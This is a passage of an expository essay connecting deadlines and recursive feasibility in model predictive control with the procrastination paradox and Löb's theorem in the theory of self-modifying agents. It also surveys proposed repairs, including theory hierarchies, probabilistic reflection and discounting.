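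If the clean-up takes five steps, check 48 is too late, because the system must start by step 46. The terminal condition that prevents other harms beyond the window also prevents a missed deadline. It requires each plan to end with the clean-up finished or with enough steps left to finish it. A plan that only waits first fails this condition at check 44, whose window ends after step 46 with only four steps left. The planner therefore schedules the start for step 46, and the system finishes exactly on time.

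Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind bounded liveness, which means that something good must happen within a stated number of steps. A designer can enforce it by adding to the state a countdown that falls by one at every step and must not reach zero before the task is complete. For a one-off task, the countdown can start when someone requests the task. For a recurring task, such as cleaning the tank every 50 steps, it should restart when a clean-up finishes. If it restarts at each check instead, the deadline moves with the window and the task can be postponed indefinitely.

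In shrinking-window MPC, every plan ends at a fixed deadline, step T, so the first plan covers T steps, the next T − 1, and the last only one. A constraint on the state at step T requires the task to be complete by then. With an exact model, the rest of the old plan always solves the new problem. It already reaches step T, so no extra step or terminal set is needed.

The old plan can still become unacceptable if the surroundings change. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, consider settings such as a robot moving among pedestrians, where the controller updates its predictions of their paths at every step. They use recorded paths to calculate an error margin for each prediction, wide enough that all the margins hold throughout the mission with a chosen probability. A planned position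 counts as safe if it is safe under at least one of the predictions made so far, allowing for that prediction's margin. The old plan met this test when the controller made it, and later predictions can only add permitted positions, so it still passes.

Stamouli and colleagues assume that their model of the robot is exact, and that pedestrians behave like those in the recordings and don't react to the robot. The first plan also has to cover the whole mission, which requires the long computations and distant predictions that a moving window avoids. The guarantee ends at step T, and if an operator keeps extending the mission before it finishes, the shrinking window becomes a moving one again.

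### Measuring the distance to the goal

For some tasks, nobody can set a completion date, but a designer can measure how much work is left. Some planners use such a measure for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language that can express rules such as "keep returning to the loading bay and never enter the workshop".

The controller of Ding, Lazar and Belta guides a robot through a finite network of places to collect rewards that it can detect only when they are nearby. Before the run, a computer calculates the distance from each state to the nearest one that counts as progress on the mission. Each new plan must end closer to such a state than the previous plan did. The distances can't keep falling forever because there are finitely many of them, so a plan eventually reaches one of these states.

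A plan that reaches the state isn't enough, since the next plan could reach it later. The controller therefore also fixes the arrival time. If one plan arrives at its fifth step, the next must arrive at its fourth, and the one after that at its third. Because the distance keeps falling, an arrival time is eventually set, and the countdown then ensures that the robot arrives on time.

In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray use a falling distance to the goal for systems whose surroundings also make moves. They divide the states into groups and order the groups by their distance from the goal. From each group, the planner solves the short problem of reaching a group closer to the goal, whatever the surroundings do within stated assumptions. A condition that holds throughout the run ensures that the next short problem also has a solution. The designer has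 to find both the ordering and this condition in advance, which can be hard for a large system.

The way progress is measured can keep a robot from reaching its target. In *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains*, Lorenzen, Alamo and colleagues (2025) simulate a robot with a box two metres wide between it and its target. The window covers two seconds, in which the robot can travel at most 62 centimetres. When they measured progress by the straight-line distance to the target, the robot drove up to the box and stayed there, because every way around the box first leads further from the target.

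They then supplied a rough path around the box and measured progress along it. Each plan has to end at rest at some point on the path, and the cost rises steeply with how much of the path remains. The robot now reached the target. It doesn't have to stay on the path, and with longer windows it takes shortcuts. Lorenzen and colleagues prove that the robot always converges to its target if the path is clear of obstacles and the cost function suits the robot (they use fourth powers for the stage cost, as Coron and colleagues do). The proof gives no arrival time. Another planner also has to find the path first, and find a new one if an unexpected obstacle blocks it.

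### Slack is the first thing to go

A fixed deadline ensures that the work gets done, but it gives the planner no reason to start early. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies this problem in "labour games", where a group of agents completes a task if they carry out U labour actions within T steps. Each action lowers the utility of the agent that performs it, so every agent prefers to contribute as little as it can without reducing the chance of completion too much.

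They first analyse one agent that can't see into the others, and find that it tends to delay its work towards the last moment that still allows completion. They call this critical completion. Waiting presumably benefits the agent because another might do the work in the meantime. The planner in the tank also starts at the last step the rule allows, but it waits because it discounts later costs.

So a generous deadline doesn't create a safety margin. If a job takes five steps and the deadline is step 50, such an agent starts at step 46. If the designer moves the deadline to step 60, the agent starts at step 56. In both cases, one failed step makes the job late.

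Suppose each of the job's five steps fails one time in ten and the system must then repeat it. If the system starts at the last possible moment, it finishes on time with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If it starts two steps earlier, the probability rises to about 97 percent. A planner with an accurate failure rate in its model and a large penalty for lateness would start earlier. A planner whose model underestimates the failure rate wouldn't, so the designer should set its deadline at step 48 and keep the last two steps in reserve. Setting a separate deadline for each part of the job also helps, because it reveals a delay while there is still time to respond.

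Schiavone and colleagues find that agents in a group prefer to work in one unbroken run, and that everyone can tell when an agent has committed to finishing. Less capable agents then have no reason to contribute. Experiments in which agents learn to play the game support this analysis. A designer who wants every agent to contribute would do better to give each one its own task and deadline than to set a single deadline for the group.

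### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the task.

1. **The date is known.** Put a countdown in the state and make sure that no check resets it. If the system can compute a plan all the way to the date, use a shrinking window. Otherwise, keep the moving window and require each plan to leave enough time to finish. In both cases, give the planner an earlier date than the real one.

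2. **Only the remaining work can be measured.** Require the measure to fall by a minimum amount at every step, or over a fixed number of steps if progress is uneven. Dividing the starting value by the minimum fall gives the longest possible delay, and if that is longer than anyone would accept, the minimum is too small. When the measure is the planner's own cost, a terminal cost or a weighted tail suits a task that ends at rest, and linear weights suit one that runs in a cycle. Check that waiting costs something and that small remaining errors are worth correcting.

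3. **Neither the date nor the remaining work is known.** An engineer who looks for an intermittent fault may be in this position. No method can guarantee that the search succeeds, but a designer can still prevent the system from putting it off. One way is to hold the system to the starting date in its first plan, allow a fixed number of postponements, and then pass the decision to a person.

Another option in the third case is a penalty that grows with each postponement. In *Incentives for Procrastinators*, Rabin and O'Donoghue study people who put off a task whose burden varies and is known only to them, so some of their delays are sensible. They find that the best incentives typically punish delay more as time passes. The same idea helps a designer who doesn't know how much a planner saves by waiting. In the tank, putting off the clean-up by one step saves 1. If the penalty is 0.1 for the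 first postponement, 0.2 for the second and so on, waiting stops being worthwhile after about ten steps. If the saving were 2, it would take about twenty. The count of postponements has to carry over from one check to the next, because a planner that starts again from 0.1 each time will always find it worth waiting.

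## The procrastination paradox: relying on one's own later decisions

A penalty for delay works on a planner that waits because waiting saves it something. But an agent can also put off a task when waiting saves nothing, because it has what looks like a proof that the task will get done anyway. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide, call this the procrastination paradox.

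### The button

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates the paradox with a button. An agent wants the button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same source code.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor at the next step will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed even if the successor waits too. The agent concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

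In the pump example, every plan included a date for the repair. The button agent's argument doesn't specify a step at which anyone presses the button, so no missed date can reveal the mistake.

Following a framework by Orseau and Ring, Fallenstein and Soares treat the agent as part of the world it acts in, so it has to reason about its successor. Some older models, such as Hutter's AIXI, assume that the agent's future versions will choose the best actions. An agent that can rewrite its own code can't assume this. It has to predict its successor as it would predict anything else, and leaving the code unchanged is one of the possible modifications. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* also examines the case where the successor may be far more intelligent than the present agent. The agent then can't predict each of the successor's decisions and needs some general reason to rely on them.

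### A suggester and a verifier

In the formal model, an agent makes an observation $o$ and chooses an action $a$. The function $EU(o,a)$ gives the expected utility of that choice, between 0 and 1. The agent never has to calculate this number, but it can use the function's definition in proofs.

The agent also has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action $\pi_{fb}(o)$ for every observation. The default might be to do nothing. A component called the suggester looks for something better. It may be very clever, but the designers don't fully trust it, so it must submit each suggested action together with a formal proof of the target theorem

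$$EU(o,a)\;\ge\;EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)).$$

The proof must be in a fixed theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The verifier checks it line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the default action.

If everything that $T$ proves is true, this agent never does worse than its fallback policy, because its action is either the default or one that provably does at least as well. The design resembles Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a related rule for software that inspects and modifies itself, under which every modification must carry a proof.

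### How the verifier comes to approve waiting

In the button example there is only one possible observation, so we can leave it out. Let action 1 be pressing and action 0 waiting, and let $s$ be the action that an agent of this design takes. Then:

- Pressing has value 1, so $EU(1)=1$.
- Waiting has the value of whatever the same agent does next, so $EU(0)=EU(s)$.
- The fallback is to press.

Write $\varphi(a)$ for the statement $EU(a)\ge EU(1)$, that action $a$ is at least as good as pressing. Write $\Box_T\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. To get approval for waiting, the suggester needs a proof of $\varphi(0)$:

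| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s=1$, or $\Box_T\varphi(s)$ | The successor's code: it presses unless its verifier has accepted a proof |
| 2 | $\varphi(1)$ | Pressing is as good as pressing |
| 3 | If $\Box_T\varphi(s)$, then $\varphi(s)$ | **Trust in the successor's proofs** |
| 4 | $\varphi(s)$ | Lines 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | $EU(0)=EU(s)$ | The definition of waiting |
| 6 | $\varphi(0)$ | Lines 4 and 5 |

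If $T$ contains line 3 as an axiom, the proof is valid and the verifier approves waiting. The suggester can submit the same six lines at every step, and the agent will then wait forever. It does worse than its fallback policy, which would have pressed the button immediately.

If the agent always waits, $s$ is 0 and the definition of waiting becomes $EU(0)=EU(0)$, which is true whatever value $EU(0)$ has. The proof gives a value of at least 1, but a button that nobody ever presses is worth 0. Lines 1, 2 and 5 are still true of this agent. Line 3 is false, because $T$ proves that waiting is as good as pressing, but waiting is worse.

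### Löb's theorem

The problem is in line 3, which relies on $T$ including the assumption that everything $T$ proves is true. The designers believe this about $T$, or they wouldn't have used it in the verifier, but making it part of $T$ causes trouble, as Löb's theorem (1955) shows.

In words, if a theory can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. In symbols:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box_T\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi .$$

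The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The theorem holds for any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. The proof uses three facts about provability in such a theory:

- If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ proves $\Box A$.
- $T$ proves that if $\Box(A\to B)$ and $\Box A$, then $\Box B$.
- $T$ proves that if $\Box A$, then $\Box\Box A$.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, the method produces a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then φ". Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$.

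1. $T$ proves $L\to(\Box L\to\varphi)$, because of how we constructed $L$.
2. By the first two facts, $T$ proves $\Box L\to(\Box\Box L\to\Box\varphi)$.
3. By the third fact, $\Box L$ already implies $\Box\Box L$, so $T$ proves $\Box L\to\Box\varphi$.
4. Together with the supposition, this gives $\Box L\to\varphi$.
5. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$.
6. By the first fact, $T$ proves $\Box L$. With step 4, $T$ proves φ.

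The argument works for any φ. A theory that asserts its own soundness contains $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for every φ, so it proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. In that case $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, so a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

The agent could also do worse than wait. Suppose it could smash the button, an option with value 0. A theory that proves everything also proves that 0 ≥ 1, so the verifier would approve smashing the button if the suggester submitted the proof. Requiring a proof that the suggested action is strictly better than the fallback wouldn't help, because the theory proves that too.

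### The opposite failure

The obvious response is to leave out line 3. If $T$ is plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, the six-line proof fails at the third line, so the agent falls back on pressing the button at the first step.

If the suggester finds a proof whenever one exists, this agent could have waited one step without harm, but a consistent $T$ can't prove this. Consider the claim that the button will get pressed if the agent waits now. If $T$ proves the claim, every successor waits and the claim is false. If $T$ doesn't prove it, the successor presses at the next step and the claim is true. The claim is therefore true exactly when $T$ can't prove it, like the sentence Gödel used in his first incompleteness theorem.

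Losing the option to wait one step doesn't matter. But the agent also can't approve useful changes to itself. Suppose that a rewrite would make its program run twice as fast and change nothing else. Fallenstein and Soares express the value of such an action as

$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'\big(o',\pi'(o')\big),$$

where $\pi'$ is the successor's policy and $P'(o')$ is the probability that the successor's next observation is $o'$. The first term covers the possibility that the successor doesn't get to observe and act in the normal way, for instance because something has damaged the machine. To approve the rewrite, the agent can proceed in two parts:

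- Show that if the successor simply followed its own fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the agent's present default action.
- Show that the successor's actual choices are at least as good as those of its fallback policy.

The first part depends on the environment and may be easy. The suggester-verifier design is supposed to guarantee the second, and its designers convinced themselves that it does by assuming that $T$ is sound. The agent would need to make the same assumption about the theory its successor uses. If that theory is also $T$, Löb's theorem rules the assumption out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

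A machine that relies on an assistant to find proofs faces the same difficulty. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has verified some sentence. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports a proof of the sentence, the machine knows that the sentence is provable but can't conclude that it is true. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows the check will succeed. It can therefore never act on an astronomically long proof, even when there is a short proof that the long one exists.

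The designer can handle both cases by letting the machine act whenever the sentence is provable, whether or not the machine has proved it. But Weaver shows that this isn't enough in general. The machine may prove "either the sentence is true or it is provable" without being able to prove either half. Permission to act may also depend on a statement about all numbers, such as "the system is safe at every step $n$". The machine may prove that the statement is provable for each particular $n$ and still be unable to prove it for all $n$.

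The theory's consistency is an example. For any number $g$, a finite calculation shows whether $g$ encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The theory can therefore prove that, for each $g$, it proves that $g$ doesn't encode such a proof. (If some $g$ did, the theory would be inconsistent and would prove everything, including that $g$ doesn't.) But the theory can't prove that no $g$ encodes such a proof, because it would then be proving its own consistency.

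Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle too. A Gödel machine can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't prove the consistency of a proposed replacement that uses the same theory. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged, because it can't rule out that its theory contains a contradiction and that its future self will use it to "prove" the merits of some policy that happens to be the best possible.

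The designer seems to face a dilemma. If the agent fully trusts its successor's proofs, it can postpone pressing the button forever, but if it doesn't trust them at all, it presses the button and can't justify improving itself. A design that lets the agent justify improving itself must also prevent endless postponement.

### Is this only a problem for agents that use proofs?

Few real systems act on formal proofs, and the paradox may not matter for those that don't. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs don't make an agent especially reliable. A proof about the environment rests on arbitrary assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's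 source code, at least when an agent wants to be very confident about some property of that code.

The informal argument about the button, however, requires no formal proofs, only an agent that treats its successor's having a good argument as sufficient reason to believe the conclusion. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same problem arises in logics of knowledge and belief. If $\Box$ is read as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", the three facts used in the proof of Löb's theorem become familiar assumptions about an ideal reasoner. One of them is that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

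S4 and S5, two standard logics of knowledge, add that whatever the agent knows is true, which is $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ again. KD45, a standard logic of belief, adds only that the agent never believes a contradiction, but that is enough to apply Löb's theorem with 0 = 1 as φ. The usual versions of all three are consistent because they can't express self-referential sentences, and they become inconsistent once they can. This is a problem when someone uses them to model an agent that reasons about its own reasoning.

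### An agent that is 99 percent sure

Perhaps an agent could avoid the dilemma by trusting its successor almost completely instead of completely. This was one of the hopes for a probabilistic logic by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The logic assigns a probability $P(\varphi)$ to every sentence φ, including sentences about $P$ itself. It satisfies a reflection principle:

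$$\text{if } a<P(\varphi)<b,\ \text{ then } P\big(\text{“}a<P(\varphi)<b\text{”}\big)=1 .$$

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but need not be certain of their exact values. It can therefore handle a sentence such as "this sentence has a probability below one half" by giving it a probability of exactly one half while remaining unsure whether the value is slightly below that. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* credits Christiano with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to find such an assignment. The theorem shows that the assignment exists but not how to compute it.

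In 2014 Fallenstein found that this system also suffers from the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares describe the result as "almost the same form" of the problem. In a simple version, the agent presses the button at each step $t$ unless it is at least 99 percent sure that somebody will press it later. Let $p_t$ be the probability that somebody presses it after step $t$.

1. A press after step $t+1$ is also a press after step $t$, so $p_{t+1}\le p_t$.
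2. Suppose that $p_t$ is below 0.99 at some step. Then $p_{t+1}$ is below 0.99 as well.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that $p_{t+1}$ is below 0.99. It is therefore certain that the successor will press the button at step $t+1$.
4. That would be a press after step $t$, so $p_t=1$, which contradicts the supposition.

So $p_t$ is at least 0.99 at every step, the agent always waits, and nobody ever presses the button. The same argument holds if the threshold is raised to 99.9999 percent.

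Unlike the theory that asserted its own soundness, this system is consistent. It obeys the rules of probability and is still almost certain of something false. If $p_t$ is strictly above 0.99 at every step, the system is certain, for each particular step, that nobody presses the button at that step, yet it is more than 99 percent sure that somebody presses it at some step.

Researchers are still working out when one probabilistic reasoner should trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a research stream that studies this question using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims with limited computing power. One such reasoner represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents progress in AI.

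### Oracles that can answer either way

The paradox also arises for reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable output of any program, even one that consults the oracle itself. They avoid contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases.

Each step $i$ has two programs. $A_i$ outputs 1 if the agent at step $i$ presses the button. $B_i$ outputs 1 if that agent or any later one presses it, and it checks the later ones by querying the oracle about $B_{i+1}$. The agent at step $i$ must press if the probability that $B_{i+1}$ outputs 1 is below 1. Otherwise, it may press or not.

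Suppose that $B_i$ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Then so does $B_{i+1}$, because $B_i$ outputs 1 whenever $B_{i+1}$ does. But then the agent at step $i$ has to press the button, which makes the probability for $B_i$ equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. Every $B_i$ must therefore output 1 with probability 1.

This puts no restriction on what the agents do. The oracle can consistently answer that the button gets pressed at step 1 or later, at step 2 or later, and so on, while no agent ever presses it. Each answer is correct if the next one is. It is equally consistent for the agent at step 5 to press the button. So an agent using a reflective oracle can wait forever but doesn't have to, whereas under the 99 percent rule it logically must wait.

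### A chain of reasoning with no base case

In all these versions, the agent's confidence at one step rests on its successor's confidence at the next. Let $R(n)$ be the claim that somebody presses the button at step $n$ or later. If $R(1)$ is true then so is $R(0)$, if $R(2)$ is true then so is $R(1)$, and so on. These conditional statements are all true even if nobody ever presses the button. To prove $R(0)$ by induction, the agent also needs a base case, which is some step $n$ for which it can establish $R(n)$ without relying on $R(n+1)$, but it doesn't have one.

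The proof of recursive feasibility also links each check to the next, but it starts from a first plan that passed and works forward. The argument about the button works backward from later steps, so it has no starting point if there is no last step.

A last step gives this reasoning a base case. Suppose the button stops working after step 100. The agent at step 100 has no successor to rely on, so waiting is worth 0 and it presses. The agent at step 99 can work through its successor's computation and see that the successor will press, so it can safely wait. Every earlier agent can wait for the same reason, and the button gets pressed at step 100 at the latest. The planner with a fixed deadline for cleaning the tank behaved similarly. The paradox can arise only if the relation between agents and their successors isn't well-founded, meaning that it contains an endless chain of successors.

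Giving each agent a different theory that proves the next one's soundness doesn't help. No theory then asserts its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't make the theories inconsistent. But a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, presented in a December 2013 workshop note by Yudkowsky, shows that all the theories in any such infinite series have only nonstandard models. The theories' axioms hold only in number systems with extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number.

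Yudkowsky calls this the Procrastination Theorem, and the button example illustrates it. Each agent can prove in its own theory that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. The agent trusts its successor's theory, so it concludes that somebody will press the button, and waits. Every theory then proves that the button gets pressed at some step, although nobody presses it at any ordinary step (0, 1, 2 and so on). Their conclusion can be true only if "some step" refers to one of the extra numbers, which no agent ever reaches. Weaker kinds of trust between theories avoid the problem, and discounting later rewards can also help.

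Some readers doubt that the paradox needs solving, because no machine runs forever and many sensible methods of reasoning break down in infinite problems. One answer is that a person sees at once that the button gets pressed only if somebody presses it at some particular step, so a formal account of reasoning that misses this leaves out something people rely on. Another is that the agent can make the mistake without running forever, as long as its model of the future has no last step. If its operators switch it off after ten years and its model doesn't include the shutdown, it will have waited for ten years with a seemingly good argument for waiting at every step.

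## Repairing the paradox, and how the repairs compare with those in control

A repair has to let an agent rely on its successor without letting every successor pass the task on in the same way. Some proposed repairs change the theory each successor uses in its proofs, or limit which of its successor's claims an agent believes. Others keep the logic unchanged and make waiting less attractive.

### A supply of theories that runs out

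Fallenstein and Soares describe a design in which each successor uses a weaker theory than the agent before it. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add to $T_n$ the assumption that everything $T_n$ proves is true. No theory in the series includes the assumption that everything it proves is true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on down to $T_0$.

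This design gets the button pressed. The agent with $T_0$ can't justify waiting, so it presses. The agent with $T_1$ can wait, because it knows that its successor will either press or have a proof in $T_0$ that somebody will, and it believes what $T_0$ proves. If the first agent has $T_7$, the agents can therefore pass the task on at most seven times, and one of them presses by the eighth step.

The drawback is that the agent can approve only seven successors. Continuing to run unchanged code also counts as creating a successor, so a machine that acts once a second would use up its approvals in seven seconds. If it started with theory number 1,000,000, the approvals would last less than twelve days, and the button might stay unpressed the whole time.

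### Why an endless supply goes wrong

An endless series, in which each $T_n$ proves the soundness of $T_{n+1}$, would remove this limit but does not work as a repair. A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, given in Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), shows that if all the theories include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, they have only nonstandard models.

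A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold. The intended model of Peano arithmetic consists of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but there are others. To get one, we can add a new symbol c to the theory, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on forever. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies all of those, so no proof can reach a contradiction. A theory without a contradiction has a model, and in any model of this theory, c is larger than every ordinary number. The axioms of arithmetic can't exclude all extra numbers, but they do exclude some kinds. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* gives the example of a loop of three numbers in which adding 1 three times leads back to the start.

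Peano arithmetic has nonstandard models, but this is harmless because the ordinary numbers are also a model of it. A theory with only nonstandard models is consistent, but at least one of its theorems is false of the ordinary numbers.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reconstructs a chain of theories, devised by Albert Visser, that shows how the false theorem arises. Each $T_n$ includes the assumption that whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true, unless some number up to $n$ encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). In that case, $T_n$ is just a weak theory of arithmetic. If ZF is consistent, the exception never applies and the chain never ends.

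Let G be the claim that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Within each theory we can argue as follows:

1. If the exception applies here, G is true.
2. If it doesn't, whatever the next theory proves is true.
3. So if the next theory proves G, then G is true.

This is the button argument with "the exception applies" in place of "somebody presses". By reasoning like that in Löb's theorem, every theory in the chain then proves G. If ZF is consistent, no ordinary number makes G true, so only an extra number could.

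### Trusting successors about safety only

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the endless chain but asks less of it. Each theory is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

$$T_n=\mathrm{PA}+\big(\text{if } n \text{ does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then } T_{n+1}\text{ is consistent}\big).$$

For any particular n, a finite calculation confirms that n encodes no contradiction, so $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true of the ordinary numbers.

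The proof that these theories are consistent assumes that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction, the chain would stop at the number n that encodes it. $T_n$ would then be equivalent to Peano arithmetic, $T_{n-1}$ to Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to $T_0$. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, so it proves that if $T_0$ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If $T_0$ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and so could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

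If a finite calculation can settle what happens at each step, an agent that knows the next theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs about safety. Suppose $T_{n+1}$ proves the false claim "at every step, nothing bad has happened so far". Then something bad happens at some particular step. A finite calculation shows this, so $T_{n+1}$ proves it too and is inconsistent. An agent can therefore use the chain to approve successors indefinitely for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", which is Fallenstein's example.

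The argument fails for "somebody will press the button at some step" because this is a liveness claim, which no finite calculation can show to be false. The agent has no grounds for believing a successor's proof of such a claim, so it presses the button itself, which is the right action here. But the same limit stops an agent from leaving its successor any task that has no deadline, even when the successor would do it better.

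The chain also has smaller drawbacks. Each theory proves slightly more than the next one, although Fallenstein shows that their strength, by a standard measure, stops falling after finitely many steps. Peano arithmetic can prove for each theory separately that it proves that the next one can be trusted, but it can't prove this for the whole chain at once. Łełyk and Walsh cite a result by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay that the same is true of every such chain that a computer can list.

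*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a research workshop, raises a more practical objection. An agent of this kind has to rewrite itself at every step, because it can't prove that an exact copy of itself would be safe. Most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would prefer to destroy themselves, since they can't prove that they will remain safe, and this agent avoids that only by constantly replacing itself with a slightly different successor. An agent that uses another design, called model polymorphism, can leave its code unchanged. It also avoids the paradox, because it relies on copies of itself for later decisions but not for the present one.

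### How far trust can go

Recent work in logic allows more trust than Fallenstein's chain does. Łełyk and Walsh ask for which kinds of claim there can be an endless chain of theories that are right about such claims and that each prove the next one right about them. For chains that a computer can list, the answers are:

| Kind of claim | Example | Does such a chain exist? |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | The tank never overflows | Yes |
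| At some step | Somebody presses the button | Yes |
| After every step, at some later step | Somebody always cleans the tank again | Yes |
| From some step on, at every step | The tank ends up clean for good | No |

Visser's theories are wrong even about some claims of the form "at some step", because they prove G, which has this form and is false. Pakhomov and Walsh proved the impossibility in the last row. Łełyk and Walsh find that, for some ways of describing a chain, a chain does exist in that case too, but no computer could list it.

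The second row suggests another repair for the button, although Łełyk and Walsh don't discuss agents. Suppose each agent searches for a proof up to a fixed limit and presses if it finds none, so that a finite calculation settles whether it presses. If an agent uses a theory from such a chain and finds a proof that somebody will press later, then somebody will, so the agents can't all wait. Each agent still has the argument for waiting available, but at some step the proof must be too long for the agent to find within its limit, and that agent presses. It is unclear how useful this would be, since the known chains generally depend on self-reference and other artificial tricks.

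### Making waiting worse than pressing

The button agent doesn't care when somebody presses the button. An agent that preferred an earlier press would have a reason not to wait. Suppose every step from the press onward yields a reward of 1, and successive steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. Pressing at once is then worth 1, pressing after one wait 0.9, pressing after ten waits about 0.35, and never pressing 0.

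Discounting also changes what kind of claim the agent has to prove. Let $u_t(a)$ be the reward at step t, between 0 and 1, if the agent now takes action a, let $b$ be its fallback action, and let $\gamma_t$ be the weight of step t. Fallenstein and Soares show that "a is worth at least as much as b" is equivalent to the statement that, for all numbers $m$ and $n$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,u_t(a)+\sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,u_t(b).$$

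The second sum on the left is the most that all the steps after $m$ could still add. If the weights and rewards are computable, a finite calculation settles the inequality for each pair of numbers, so the statement has the same "at every step" form as a safety claim. Suppose a successor claims a policy is worth at least 0.5, but nobody presses the button in the first seven steps. The remaining steps can add at most 0.48, which refutes the claim. Discounting therefore gives the task an implicit deadline, and trusting successors' safety claims is enough to enforce it.

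The agent still needs a sound theory, since a theory that asserts its own soundness would also prove that 0.9 is at least 1.

A discount can also make the agent act too soon when waiting would be worthwhile. In an example from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent that first acts in cycle k receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Without discounting, acting later is always better, so an agent that maximises its reward over an unlimited future never acts and receives nothing. With a discount of 10 percent per cycle, it acts in cycle 4 and receives 0.75, and with a discount of 0.1 percent, it acts in cycle 32 and receives about 0.97. Whatever the discount, some task requires the agent to wait longer than it will.

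*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses a discount that needs no fixed time scale because the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a discount of this kind on a simulated agent. The agent was short-sighted for some time, taking a small immediate reward at every step. As delayed rewards gained weight, it stopped putting off the larger reward and soon collected it consistently.

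Discounting also faces an ethical objection, because it makes sufficiently late events almost irrelevant. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* asks whether any number of years of a wonderful civilisation, followed by its end, is almost as good as one that lasts forever. A designer who thinks not would have to discount the task without discounting everything else.

A small chance that the successor fails has a similar effect. If the machine has a 1 percent chance at each step of breaking permanently before it can press the button, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses now. Fallenstein and Soares's formula for the value of a rewrite already has a term for this. The failure has to be permanent, though. If a successor misses the button 1 percent of the time but can keep trying without limit, it is certain to press it eventually, so waiting does not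 lower the expected value.

This repair gets weaker as the machine gets more reliable. If the chance of breaking down falls to one in a million, any benefit from waiting larger than one in a million outweighs it. An agent whose choices are partly random doesn't have this problem. If every successor has at least a 1 percent chance of pressing, whatever it believes, the chance that nobody presses in 500 steps is below 1 percent. But such an agent will sometimes press buttons it shouldn't.

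### Weaver, Löb-safe logics and work on trust

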